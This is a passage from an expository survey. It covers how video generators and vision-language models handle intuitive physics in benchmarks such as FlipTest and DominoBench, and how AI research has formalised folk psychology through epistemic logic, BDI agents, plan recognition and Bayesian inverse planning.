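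*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) shows that results depend heavily on the probe. An IntPhys 2 scene counted as correct only if both possible clips scored above both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve in one scene out of six. On VideoMAE, a simple probe that averages the model's activity over the clip passed 31.4% of scenes, while a more powerful probe that could compare different moments passed 73.9%. The higher figure is uncertain because the test set had only 51 scenes and a powerful probe may learn part of the task itself. It also can't be compared directly with the 55–68% range, which is for single clips.

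VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, had the best result on IntPhys 2 in this study. V-JEPA had the best result on a second test, Minimal Video Pairs, getting 95.0% of pairs right. Garrido and colleagues had found a large advantage for predicting features, but they measured the models' own predictions, while a probe measures what information can be extracted from a model. Both findings can be right if a pixel-predicting model contains the relevant information but its effect on the prediction error is hidden by errors on thousands of details, such as leaves.

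### Boxes at the edge of a table

A video generator that carries physical information should be able to use it to show what happens next. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlipTest, which checks this with minimal pairs, nearly identical test items whose correct answers differ. In one pair, a 20 cm cube rests near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 cm inside the edge in the first picture, so it will stay, and 2.9 cm past the edge in the second, so it will fall. The model generates a video from each picture separately, using a prompt that mentions both outcomes without indicating which is correct. It solves the pair only if both videos end correctly.

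Let $m$ be the quantity that decides the outcome, such as how far the centre of mass is past the edge. The event happens if $m > 0$, and the two pictures in a pair have values of $m$ just below and just above zero. In other pairs, the outcome depends on whether a ball fits through a pipe, which side of a seesaw is heavier or whether a gap between dominoes is too wide. Of the 300 pairs, drawn from 25 tasks, half come from a physics simulator. The other 150 pairs show everyday scenes, but only 59 of their 300 pictures are from filmed events, and the rest are edited photographs or synthetic stills.

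The scoring matters, because most other tests rate each video by itself. A model that made the cube fall convincingly every time would get a good rating for realism, and would be right about half the pictures. On FlipTest it scores zero, since it gets one picture in every pair wrong. More generally, suppose a model cannot tell the two pictures apart and shows a fall with probability $p$ each time. It solves the pair if it shows no fall for the first picture and a fall for the second, so

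$$P(\text{solved}) = (1-p)\,p \le \tfrac14.$$

A model that ignores the difference between the pictures scores at most 25%, which it reaches by answering at random with $p = 0.5$. If it shows a fall nine times out of ten, it scores 9%. A model that ignores the difference and usually gives the same answer should therefore score below 25%.

The best of the 11 video models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%, solving 31.3% of the everyday pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones. The worst averaged 5.7%. No model solved any simulated pair with a box at the edge of a desk. When both videos in a pair had clear outcomes, those outcomes were the same in 72% of everyday pairs and 89% of simulated ones.

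Two other language models judged what each video showed. A video counted as wrong if the judges disagreed or could not tell, for example because the box had split in two. This rule lowers the scores relative to a coin flip, but it does not explain the result. Among the simulated pairs in which Gemini Omni Flash gave two clear outcomes, it solved 8 out of 112, or 7%.

A model might also solve a pair by changing its answer whenever anything in the picture changes. To detect this, Luo and colleagues added control sets of four pictures that change in equal steps. For example, a box might have 38%, 46%, 54% and 62% of its width over the edge. Only the middle step, from 46% to 54%, crosses the tipping point, so a model that tracks the box's position relative to the edge should change its answer only at that step. They subtracted the rate of answer changes at the outer steps from the rate at the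 middle step. The difference was between −0.07 and +0.07 for every video model, and none of these values was distinguishable from zero.

Finally, the sweeps, which covered four tasks with four scenes each, moved the box or its equivalent through 30 positions, most of them close to the tipping point. A perfect predictor would switch from "stays" to "falls" at the tipping point. A predictor with only rough estimates of position would change its answers gradually, following an S-shaped curve. The three video models in this part of the study produced nearly flat lines. Even with the box far over the edge, they were hardly more likely to show it falling than when it was well supported.

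The noisy observer from the example of the block on the shelf, with the same typical error of 2 cm, would do much better. Judging each picture once, it would solve about 43% of the hardest box pairs, where the cube's centre is 0.8 cm from the tipping point, and about 98% of the easiest, where the centre is 4.5 cm away. These percentages are calculated, not measured in people, but they show that a model could be quite imprecise and still beat every video model on boxes.

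### Seeing, deciding and drawing

To generate the right video, a model has to locate the objects in a picture, predict what will happen, and draw it. Luo and colleagues separated these steps by giving the same pictures to systems that could skip some of them. One was Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. A second was the same model working as an agent, which wrote code to measure the picture before answering. A third also built the scene in a physics engine and simulated it there.

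| System | What it had to do | Everyday pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best video model | See, decide and draw | 31.3% |
| Best video model, told the outcome | Draw | 86.7% |
| Vision-language model | See and decide | 87.3% |
| Agent that measures the picture with code | See and decide | 93.3% |
| Agent that measures and simulates | See and decide | Over 91% |

The second row shows that the video model can usually draw the correct future when the prompt states it. Over all pairs, everyday and simulated, stating the outcome raised the model's score from 18.3% to 73.7%. (One judge scored these videos instead of two, which makes only a small difference.) The model still has trouble with drawing, especially in the simulated scenes, where it solved only 60.7% even with the answer in the prompt. But more of its failures come from not working out what will happen.

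The vision-language model's results show that the pictures contain enough information. In the sweeps, the model judged 74.2% of pictures correctly overall but only 38% of those nearest the tipping point, which is worse than guessing. Its errors were biased. It said that 42 resting blocks would slide and that 25 collapsing stacks would stand. The error about stacks is the opposite of the one people made about the delicately balanced tower of blocks. The stacks were different, so this is only a hint that a system can beat the video models without judging as people do.

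Measuring the picture removed nearly all of these errors, and the agent got only 3 of the 480 sweep pictures wrong. Running the physics engine afterwards changed its answer in 4 of 761 cases. This fits Davis and Marcus's argument that people often reach an answer without simulating, but FlipTest was almost bound to favour that conclusion because its designers chose events whose outcomes depend on a single quantity. Once an agent has measured the overhang, a rule about centres of mass is enough. Predicting where ten falling blocks will land would be a fairer test of whether simulation helps.

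### How a model can know and still get it wrong

Esmati and colleagues found physical information inside video generators, and Luo and colleagues found that such generators do not use the physical facts that determine what happens next. The two studies used different versions of the models, but the results would be compatible even if the versions were the same.

The tests differ in how much of the event the model sees. A probe on IntPhys uses the network's activity for a complete video, including the moment when the ball fails to reappear. In FlipTest, the model sees one picture from before anything has happened and must predict the outcome from a gap of a few centimetres. A person can recognise that a video of a floating box is absurd without being able to tell whether a particular box is about to fall.

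A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its output. A probe learns from labelled examples which patterns of activity go with impossible clips, but the rest of the network may not use those patterns. Esmati and colleagues tested this by adding noise to one layer at a time and generating new videos. In WAN, noise did the most damage in the early layers, while the probes worked best at layer 22 of 30. The output therefore depends most on different layers from the one where the information is easiest to read. This is only partial evidence about cause, because noise in an early layer also disturbs every layer after it.

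Training may do little to teach a generator to connect a cube's overhang with whether it falls. Films of a falling cube and a resting cube can both look realistic. Their first frames differ only by a thin strip of pixels, and few home videos or film scenes depend on such a small difference. A generator can therefore reduce its training error a great deal by learning how falling looks, but very little by learning to measure an overhang. Luo and colleagues propose training on minimal pairs, so that a model has to distinguish two nearly identical pictures with different futures, but they have not yet tried it.

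### Whether size or a different goal would help

The best video model in FlipTest, a recent one from a large company, still solved fewer pairs than a coin flip would. Within the Cosmos family, which Nvidia built for robots and other physical uses, the average rose from 10.3% for an older model to 13.7% for the largest new one. An open general-purpose generator, Wan2.2, scored 14.0%, and so did a version of it with extra training in reasoning. Two models built for robotics scored 8.0% and 6.3%. Punzo and colleagues also found no steady gain from size when they probed small and large versions of the same models.

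These comparisons suggest that a somewhat larger model of the same kind will not start to measure overhangs, though they can't rule out a change at much larger scale. The models also differ in training videos and design, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

The effect of the training goal is even less clear. V-JEPA does not generate video, so it was not among the 11 models, and its success on IntPhys doesn't show that it would distinguish the two boxes. The vision-language model did distinguish them, at least when they were not too close to the tipping point. But it differs from the video models in many ways besides its training goal, including the vast amount of text it learned from, some of which explains when things fall over.

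### From measuring to calculating

Vision-language models also have trouble when one event leads to another. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tests 30 of them on pictures of chain reactions made of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. Someone in the picture pushes a ball, and the model must say which of the other people a moving object will hit. The test has 427 minimal pairs, in which a small change determines whether one person is hit. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw with spikes on its underside. The ball outweighs a counterweight 1.25 squares wide, bringing the spikes down on the person below, but if the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't move.

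Without help, no model was right about the deciding person more than 75% of the time. Giving the same answer for both pictures would score 50%. The best model got everyone's fate right in both pictures for 40% of pairs, and four Claude models did so for only 15–16%. The Claude models usually gave a believable account of the chain reaction in one picture, then repeated it for the other.

Ferrara then gave increasingly specific hints to find out what the models were missing. On a smaller set of pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 was right about the deciding person 59% of the time without hints. Pointing to the seesaw, or whichever step decided the outcome, raised this to 65%. Writing out the calculation for that step raised it to 91%, although the model still had to do the arithmetic and work out the consequences. With the calculation, the strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were right between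 80% and 92% of the time. Some of this gain came from quantities in the hint that a still picture cannot show, such as the ball's speed on arrival, which a model otherwise has to work out from the stated rules.

In DominoBench, replacing the picture with exact coordinates in text made little difference. For three Claude models, accuracy without hints was 57–59% with pictures and 60–64% with coordinates. But in FlipTest, better measurement removed most of the errors. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. To predict whether a box will fall, a system needs one measurement and a rule that is easy to recall. In a chain reaction, it also has to notice that the counterweight matters, calculate how fast the ball arrives, and carry the result to the next step. The Claude models had no tools, so the DominoBench results don't show how well they would do if they could write and run a simulation.

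Tools can help, but they are slow. Half of the measuring agent's runs in FlipTest took more than ten minutes for a single picture, while a glass falls from a table in about 0.4 seconds. A robot could use such measurements to decide where to put a glass down, but not to catch a falling one. Measuring from one picture also doesn't always work. The agent solved only 60% of the pairs in which it had to judge whether a stack of books would stand after someone removed its prop, because the answer depends on depth, which is hard to measure from a single view.

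## Folk psychology written as logic

A robot can measure a picture to find out where a glass is, but not where its owner thinks it is. Suppose the household robot moves the diner's glass from beside her plate to beside the jug while she answers the door. If it stores both "the glass is by the jug" and "the glass is by the plate", the two sentences contradict each other, so it has to store the second as something she believes.

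Epistemic logic represents knowledge and belief with operators. $K_a p$ means that agent $a$ knows that $p$, and $B_a p$ means that $a$ believes it. An agent can know only what is true but can believe something false. Operators can be nested, so $B_r B_d\,p$ means that the robot believes that the diner believes $p$. Davis's survey of logical common sense has a more complex example, in which Mary believes that no one besides her knows her social security number.

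In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka explained these operators in terms of possible worlds, the various ways things might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who can hear the yard but not see it. The hen there always clucks and the dog never barks. When Zoe hears clucking, she can rule out every world without a hen, but a world with a dog and a world without one both remain. She therefore knows that there is a hen and does not know whether there is a dog. In general,

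$$B_a p \text{ is true at world } w \iff p \text{ is true at every world } a \text{ considers possible at } w.$$

The definition of $K_a$ has the same form, except that the real world must be among those the agent considers possible. An agent with a false belief has ruled out the real world.

### Sally's belief, line by line

Braüner (2013), in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks*, turned the story of Sally and Anne into a short proof. Let $b(t)$ mean that the marble is in the basket at time $t$. Sally is about to leave at $t_0$ and has returned by $t_1$. The proof uses three rules:

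- Sally believes what she sees.
- She believes what she deduces.
- If she believed that something was so at an earlier time, and has no belief to the contrary about a later time, she deduces that it is still so.

The last two rules together make up what Braüner calls a "principle of inertia": beliefs persist unless something overturns them.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sally sees that $b(t_0)$ | The story |
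| 2 | $B_S\,b(t_0)$ | She believes what she sees |
| 3 | $t_0$ is earlier than $t_1$ | The story |
| 4 | $\neg B_S \neg b(t_1)$ | She was away when Anne moved the marble |
| 5 | Sally deduces that $b(t_1)$ | Lines 2, 3 and 4, by the third rule |
| 6 | $B_S\,b(t_1)$ | She believes what she deduces |
| 7 | Sally wants the marble at $t_1$ | The story |
| 8 | People who want a thing look where they believe it is | Folk psychology |
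| 9 | Sally looks in the basket | Lines 6, 7 and 8 |

Braüner's proof ends at line 6, with what Sally believes. Predicting where she looks also requires a desire and a principle connecting beliefs and desires to action, which lines 7 and 8 add.

The marble's real position appears nowhere in the proof. Braüner also analyses a task in which a child finds pencils in a Smarties tube and has to say either what they had thought was inside or what their mother would think. The two versions have exactly the same proof, but one symbol stands for an earlier time in the first version and for another person in the second. This fits the finding by Wellman and colleagues that children do equally well on their own past beliefs and on other people's. But the proof covers only the correct answer, so it does not explain why younger children say "pencils".

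The principle of inertia is too strong. If Sally came back after ten years with no opinion about the marble, the rule would still imply that she believed it was in the basket. If she had left an ice cube there instead, she would expect a puddle after an hour. Deciding whether line 4 holds then requires knowing what she expects to happen to ice, so even this small piece of folk psychology can depend on naive physics.

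### Keeping track of who saw what

Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, uses dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how actions change what agents believe, to calculate Sally's belief from the events of the story. Just before Anne acts, there is one world, $w$, in which the marble is in the basket, and both agents consider only $w$ possible. Anne's action is represented by two possible events: $e_0$, in which the marble goes into the box, and $e_1$, in which nothing happens. The event that occurs is $e_0$, and Anne believes this, but Sally believes that $e_1$ occurs.

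Pairing the world with each alternative gives two new worlds. The marble is in the box in $(w,e_0)$, the real world, and in the basket in $(w,e_1)$. In the real world, Sally considers only $(w,e_1)$ possible, so she believes the marble is in the basket.

Bolander then points out that Sally's ignorance is built into the action, so the calculation gives her a false belief even if she never leaves the room and watches Anne move the marble. Bolander fixes this by adding statements about who sees whom, so that Sally mistakes $e_0$ for $e_1$ only if she does not see Anne. This also keeps the descriptions short. An action that any of ten agents might or might not see needs 513 alternatives in the standard logic but only two in the revised one.

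The repaired logic can handle beliefs about beliefs. In one story, John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, then secretly watches through the window as Mary moves it to a box. The logic correctly derives that John believes the chocolate is in the box and that Mary believes John believes it is in the drawer. It can also answer questions with a third layer of belief with no extra work. People probably do need extra effort for the third layer, but Bolander is designing a reasoning method for machines and makes no claim about how humans reason.

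The logic assumes that anyone who does not see an action believes that nothing happened, but parents who leave a child alone with a plate of biscuits may suspect that the child has eaten some. The logic also has trouble with correcting false beliefs. If Sally looks into the basket and finds it empty, she rules out the only world she considered possible. With no worlds left, every sentence is trivially true in all of them, so by the definition she believes everything, including contradictions. Bolander proposes to handle such cases, and lies, with models that rank worlds by plausibility, so that an agent who rules out the most plausible world can turn to a less plausible one.

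### Agents who know every consequence

The main defect of the standard logic is logical omniscience: agents know everything that follows from what they know. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, trace it to two principles. The first is

$$(K_a p \land K_a(p \rightarrow q)) \rightarrow K_a q,$$

and the second is that agents know every logical truth. Both follow from the definition of knowledge. If $p$ is true in every world that Zoe considers possible, then so is anything that follows from $p$, because every possible world obeys logic. An attacker who knows a very large number would therefore know its prime factors, and researchers could not use this logic to study codes that are safe only because factoring is hard.

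Omniscience does no harm in the story of Sally and Anne, where the inferences are trivial, but it matters when people miss a consequence of what they know. Suppose a dinner guest knows that it is 10.45, the station is twenty minutes away and the last train leaves at eleven. In the standard logic, she already knows that she will miss it, so a robot using that logic would have no reason to tell her.

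One repair adds awareness. The modeller gives the agent a list $\mathcal{A}(w)$ of the sentences she is aware of at each world, and changes the definition:

$$K_a p \text{ is true at } w \iff p \text{ is true at every world } a \text{ considers possible, and } p \in \mathcal{A}(w).$$

If "I will miss the train" is not on the list, the guest does not yet know it, although it follows from what she knows. Logicians say that she knows it implicitly but not explicitly.

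This removes the false prediction, but it also allows almost any pattern of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella show that if an agent is allowed to consider no world possible, a modeller can choose the list so that the agent knows exactly the sentences in any finite set. Someone could know that Paris is in France and London is in England without knowing that London is in England and Paris is in France. Davis uses this example to argue that a theory which assumes nothing about people's reasoning is almost useless for dealing with them. Assuming perfect reasoning is no better, since nobody is capable of it. Limiting the length of proofs does not work either, because people easily follow long chains of everyday reasoning and miss some short proofs. Davis thinks the answer is a detailed theory of which inferences various kinds of people make about various subjects, and reports that nothing close to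 one exists.

### Intention as commitment

Beliefs and desires alone do not determine what someone will do, because people want many incompatible things. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intention is a separate state. A desire to play basketball this afternoon competes with other desires, but once a person intends to play, they normally keep that intention until the afternoon without reconsidering it. They also rule out films that start at the same time and think about how to get to the court.

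In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined this kind of commitment in logic. Davis gives their definition of a persistent goal, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathrm{PGoal}(a,p) \equiv \mathrm{Goal}(a,\mathrm{Later}\,p) \land B_a \neg p \land \mathrm{Before}\big(B_a p \lor B_a \Box\neg p,\; \neg\mathrm{Goal}(a,\mathrm{Later}\,p)\big).$$

The agent wants $p$ to become true, believes it is not true now, and keeps the goal until it believes either that $p$ has been achieved or that it never will be ($\Box\neg p$). Such an agent is stubborn. For example, a woman who goes to the door to collect a parcel would keep trying even after learning that it was for her neighbour. Cohen and Levesque therefore also defined a weaker version, in which the agent may drop a goal when the reason for it disappears.

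A year later Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published a logic with separate operators for belief, goal and intention. Each possible world is a tree of futures rather than a single moment, so the logic can describe what an agent could do, what it has resolved to do, and whether the attempt succeeded.

Programmers have built belief-desire-intention (BDI) software on the same idea. A household robot running such a program might go through the following loop:

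1. Perceive: the camera shows the diner leaving the table.
2. Update beliefs: her chair is empty and her plate is half full.
3. Form options: clear her plate, clear the empty plates, or wait.
4. Choose: commit to clearing the empty plates.
5. Act: pick up the first one.
6. Reconsider: keep the intention, or drop it if it has been achieved, has become impossible or is no longer worthwhile. Then return to step 1.

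The simplest version in the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* has no sixth step, and the robot carries out a whole plan before looking again. If someone put bread on one of the empty plates in the meantime, the robot would take the bread too. But a robot that rethought everything after each movement would lose the time that commitment is supposed to save.

According to Davis, some real-world applications have used BDI systems, notably the Procedural Reasoning System. The logic contributed less to these applications than one might expect. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) admit that theories and working systems had developed "with little or no connection between them", and they try to connect the two.

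### Having goals and recognising them

A robot can run the BDI loop without any folk psychology. Its "beliefs" are entries in a database and its "desires" are goals a programmer gave it. None of them has to be about anyone's mind. The robot in the example will take the half-full plate on its next round unless it also works out that the diner intends to come back. Conversely, a program with a quite different design could be good at working out what she intends.

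Davis lists several ways that understanding someone else's plan differs from making one. A planning program usually starts with a stated goal, while an observer has to infer the goal and so needs some idea of which goals are plausible. A planner needs every step, but an observer can often work out only a few features of the plan. A planner considers only plans it believes will work, while an observer may see that the other person's plan is bound to fail, as Sally's is.

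In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen treated plan recognition as logical inference. Their program has a library of plans and the actions that make them up. It assumes that the library is complete, so every observed action must belong to some plan in it. Kautz and Allen justified this assumption with McCarthy's circumscription. The program then searches for the smallest number of plans that account for all the observed actions.

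A well-known illustration has four plans. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank, hiking involves going to the woods, and cashing a cheque involves going to the bank. Someone gets a gun and goes to the bank:

$$(\mathrm{Hunt} \lor \mathrm{Rob}) \land (\mathrm{Rob} \lor \mathrm{CashCheque}).$$

If someone gets a gun and goes to a bank, a program that prefers the fewest plans concludes that this is a robbery, because one robbery explains both actions. But the person could also be a hunter stopping to cash a cheque on the way to the woods, which is far more likely. The logic can list the plans that fit, but preferring the fewest is a poor substitute for knowing how common each one is. Inverse planning addresses this directly by assigning probabilities to goals.

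Many plans fit the same actions because most actions are useful for many things, and an observer usually sees only the beginning. Even more plans fit if the person may have mistaken beliefs. When Sally walks to the basket, an observer who assumes that she knows where the marble is will conclude that she wants something else. The observer has to infer her belief and her goal together. In a talk on what a robot would need to take an adult's goals into account, Bolander and Hansen (2020) listed planning and perspective-taking as available, but described recognising goals as "only partly solved".

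### Fourteen hundred axioms

Belief and intention are a small part of folk psychology, which also includes forgetting, worrying and changing one's mind. Gordon and Hobbs (2004), in *Formalizations of Commonsense Psychology*, observed that researchers in the field seemed more comfortable with physics than with psychology, and that their theories of people covered little beyond belief and intention.

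Stuart Watt had raised a similar complaint in *The Naive Psychology Manifesto* (1995), where he argued that artificial intelligence had neglected people's ability to see one another as minds rather than bodies. He wanted to know what makes people treat something as having a mind at all, and sketched three models of that ability. Despite its title, the paper was not a psychological counterpart to Hayes's project. In *Seeing things as people* (1998), Watt rejected the label "naive psychology" because it suggested Hayes's method of writing sentences in logic without describing what controls their use.

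Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs attempted a large formal theory of folk psychology. They separated two questions that earlier work had mixed together: which concepts a theory must cover, and whether it can solve problems with them. To answer the first, Gordon collected strategies that people use in planning and reduced them to a vocabulary of about 1,000 terms. Two-thirds of the terms were psychological, according to USC Viterbi's *Everything a Computer Wanted to Know About Humans* (2017). This is a good argument that a planner needs folk psychology, because nobody had selected the strategies for being about minds.

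The resulting book, published in 2017, contains 1,400 axioms in 29 psychological theories, on subjects such as memory, goals, decisions and emotions, and 16 background theories. A simplified axiom of the kind such a theory needs for goals is

$$\mathrm{Goal}(a,q) \land B_a(p \text{ causes } q) \land \mathrm{Normal} \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Goal}(a,p).$$

In words, people normally want to do what they believe will achieve their goals. Someone who wants coffee and believes that pressing a button will produce it will want to press the button. "Normal" allows for exceptions. For example, someone who wants a warm house may not want to burn the furniture, even knowing that this would heat the house. Line 8 of the proof about Sally is a special case of this principle.

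The theory has an average of about 31 axioms for each of its 45 parts, fewer than half of the 72 that Davis and colleagues needed for containers alone. Its breadth is still an achievement, since it shows how many distinct mental concepts ordinary planning involves and how they depend on one another. But the vocabulary method measures only coverage, not whether the axioms predict what people do. "Normal" also leaves much of what a robot would need to know unstated.

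### Putting the logic to work

Logic has been most successful in small, well-defined stories, where a computer can use it to work out exactly who believes what. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, ran such a system on a humanoid robot to let it take other agents' perspectives. Bolander notes that a planner could also use the logic to create false beliefs, for example by having Anne ask Sally to step outside. But no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists if plans may use the full range of actions in dynamic epistemic logic.

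Checking a finished story is easier. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (Gattinger, 2019) reduces the Sally-Anne story to ordinary true-or-false formulas. At the end, the marble is in the basket exactly if Anne did not secretly move it, and Sally considers only states in which Anne did not. It follows that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, and software can verify this without listing every possible world. *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) instead uses dynamic epistemic logic to generate new test problems for language models, along with the correct answers.

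*BeliefNest* (2025) is a simulator that maintains one world for what an observer believes and another for what the observer thinks Sally believes. In its version of the story, a language model, GPT-4o, receives the beliefs attributed to Sally and chooses how she will try to get a diamond from a chest. Braüner's and Bolander's proofs leave out this step from belief to action.

An answer key calculated by logic is reliable only if its assumptions suit the story. Bolander's rule assumes that people never consider actions they didn't see. Under a key based on this rule, a language model's answer that Sally suspects Anne would count as wrong, though many people might suspect her too. For questions with three or four layers of belief, the key gives an ideal reasoner's answer, which may differ from the one most people give.

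## Inferring goals and beliefs by inverse planning

In inverse planning, an observer works out how someone with a particular goal and particular beliefs would act, compares this with what the person did, and raises or lowers the probability of that goal and those beliefs. The method also takes account of how likely each goal is to begin with, unlike the program that mistook a hunter with a cheque for a bank robber. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used an early version in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* to infer the goal of a simple animated figure and to predict what it would do when the obstacles around it changed.

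### From goals to actions and back

The calculation starts with ordinary planning. Let $U(a;g,b)$ be the value of action $a$ to someone with goal $g$ and beliefs $b$: roughly, what the best plan beginning with $a$ would achieve, minus what it would cost. A perfect planner would always choose the action with the highest value. Real people hesitate and make mistakes, so most models use the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

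$$P(a \mid g,b) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,U(a;g,b)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\,U(a';g,b)\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how consistently the person chooses the better option. Suppose the person takes the better of two possible steps with probability 0.8 when $\beta = 1$, or odds of 4 to 1. At $\beta = 3$ the odds rise to 64 to 1, and at $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random.

Bayes' rule then turns the prediction round. After actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$,

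$$P(g,b \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \;\propto\; P(g,b)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid g,b).$$

In words, the observer multiplies the initial probability of each combination of goal and beliefs by the probability of each action given that combination, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This version assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same, while *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a fuller version in which they change with each new observation.

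Suppose a diner gets up from the table and might be going to the kitchen or to the front door. A step left has a probability of 0.8 if she is going to the kitchen and 0.3 if she is going to the front door. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, one step left gives

$$P(\text{kitchen} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73,$$

and a second step left raises this to $0.64/(0.64+0.09) \approx 0.88$. A household robot can now predict her next move by averaging over the two goals. The probability of a third step left is $0.88 \times 0.8 + 0.12 \times 0.3 \approx 0.74$.

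The initial probabilities matter too. If the doorbell has just rung, the front door might be four times as likely as the kitchen to be her goal before she moves. One step left then raises the kitchen's probability to only 0.40, and a second step raises it to 0.64.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's guesses about goals follow such calculations. Sixteen participants watched dots, which the experimenters described as aliens, move across a grid towards one of three marked goals. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was.

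In one experiment, people watched an alien go round a wall and rated how likely its possible goals were. When the wall was solid, the alien might have been heading for either of two goals on the far side. When the wall had a gap on the shortest route to one of those goals, people rated that goal as less likely. The alien took the same path in both cases, so the ratings must have depended on a route it did not take.

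Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the model, each based on a different explanation for a change of direction. If a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way, she may be behaving erratically on the way to a single goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter. A fourth model did no planning and assumed that an alien wants whatever it last moved towards. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements.

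| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible errand on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The second column comes from 16 participants who saw a longer path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point along it. The third comes from 23 participants who saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the alien kept making a large detour through the same square, participants expected it to go through that square again.

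In the first experiment, the rule based on the latest move did almost as well as the best planning model, so a correlation of 0.97 is weak evidence for inverse planning. Better evidence comes from a few trials in which the latest move fitted two goals equally well, but the alien had earlier gone round the wall instead of through the gap. People rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, as the planning models predicted, while the simple rule predicted about equal ratings.

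No version of the model fitted best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer both the kind of goal an agent has and the specific goal. In each experiment, the version that best explained the aliens' movements also best matched people's judgements. This supports the suggestion, though they made it after seeing the results.

The experiments do not distinguish between the theory and simulation accounts of folk psychology, because an observer could get the same answers either by applying general principles about how agents plan or by running their own planning in reverse.

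### A detour that reveals a belief

The aliens could see the whole maze, so the models did not need to represent false beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed this restriction in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. The campus has two parking spots for trucks, which a Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican truck sometimes use. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

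A simplified calculation shows why this detour points to a false belief. The student chooses to walk past the Korean truck, then chooses to return to it after seeing the Lebanese one. The calculation assumes that he makes the sensible choice 90% of the time and ignores the effort of walking. Walking past is sensible only if he expects a truck he likes better than the Korean one, and returning is sensible only if he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. The table gives the probability that he makes both choices, for each order of preference and each belief about the far spot.

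| Order of preference | Expects Lebanese | Expects Mexican | Expects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lebanese, Mexican, Korean | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | 0.09 | **0.81** | 0.09 |
| Mexican, Lebanese, Korean | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

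If all 18 combinations were equally likely at first, the probability that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, and expected the Mexican truck rises from 6% to 40%. No other combination ends up above 5%. The 16 participants reached the same conclusion, even though the Mexican truck never appears in the animation.

If an observer assumes that the student knew what was behind the building, only the first column applies, and every number in it is the same. The detour then gives no information about what the student likes, because one of his two choices is odd whatever he prefers.

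The full model also represents what the student can see. Let $s$ be the situation, $p$ what he perceives, $b_0$ and $b_1$ his beliefs before and after perceiving it, $d$ his desires and $a$ his next action. Then

$$P(b_0,b_1,d,p,s \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b_1,d)\;P(b_1 \mid p,b_0)\;P(p \mid s)\;P(b_0,d,s).$$

From right to left, the factors are the initial probabilities, what someone in his position would see, how that would change his beliefs, and what he would then do. The logic for Sally and Anne also connects seeing, believing and acting, but here each connection is a matter of degree.

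In the first experiment, participants rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in scenarios that varied the trucks, the building and his path. In the second, 176 people recruited online could not see any of the three food carts and had to infer their locations from the path of someone who could. They knew which carts he preferred, and that his two favourites might be closed. On one path, he looked north, then west, then went back to the north cart. People concluded that his favourite was in the west but evidently closed, and that his second choice was in the north.

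| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Person knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement, no planning | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The numbers are again correlations with people's average judgements. The cue-based model predicted judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, but its ten weights had been fitted to those judgements, and it needed 48 new weights for the carts. The full model handled the carts with the same principles. This is good evidence that people consider beliefs and desires together, at least in small scenes with few options. Baker and colleagues excluded five of their 78 original truck scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved that way, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret foolish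 behaviour.

### Rewards against costs

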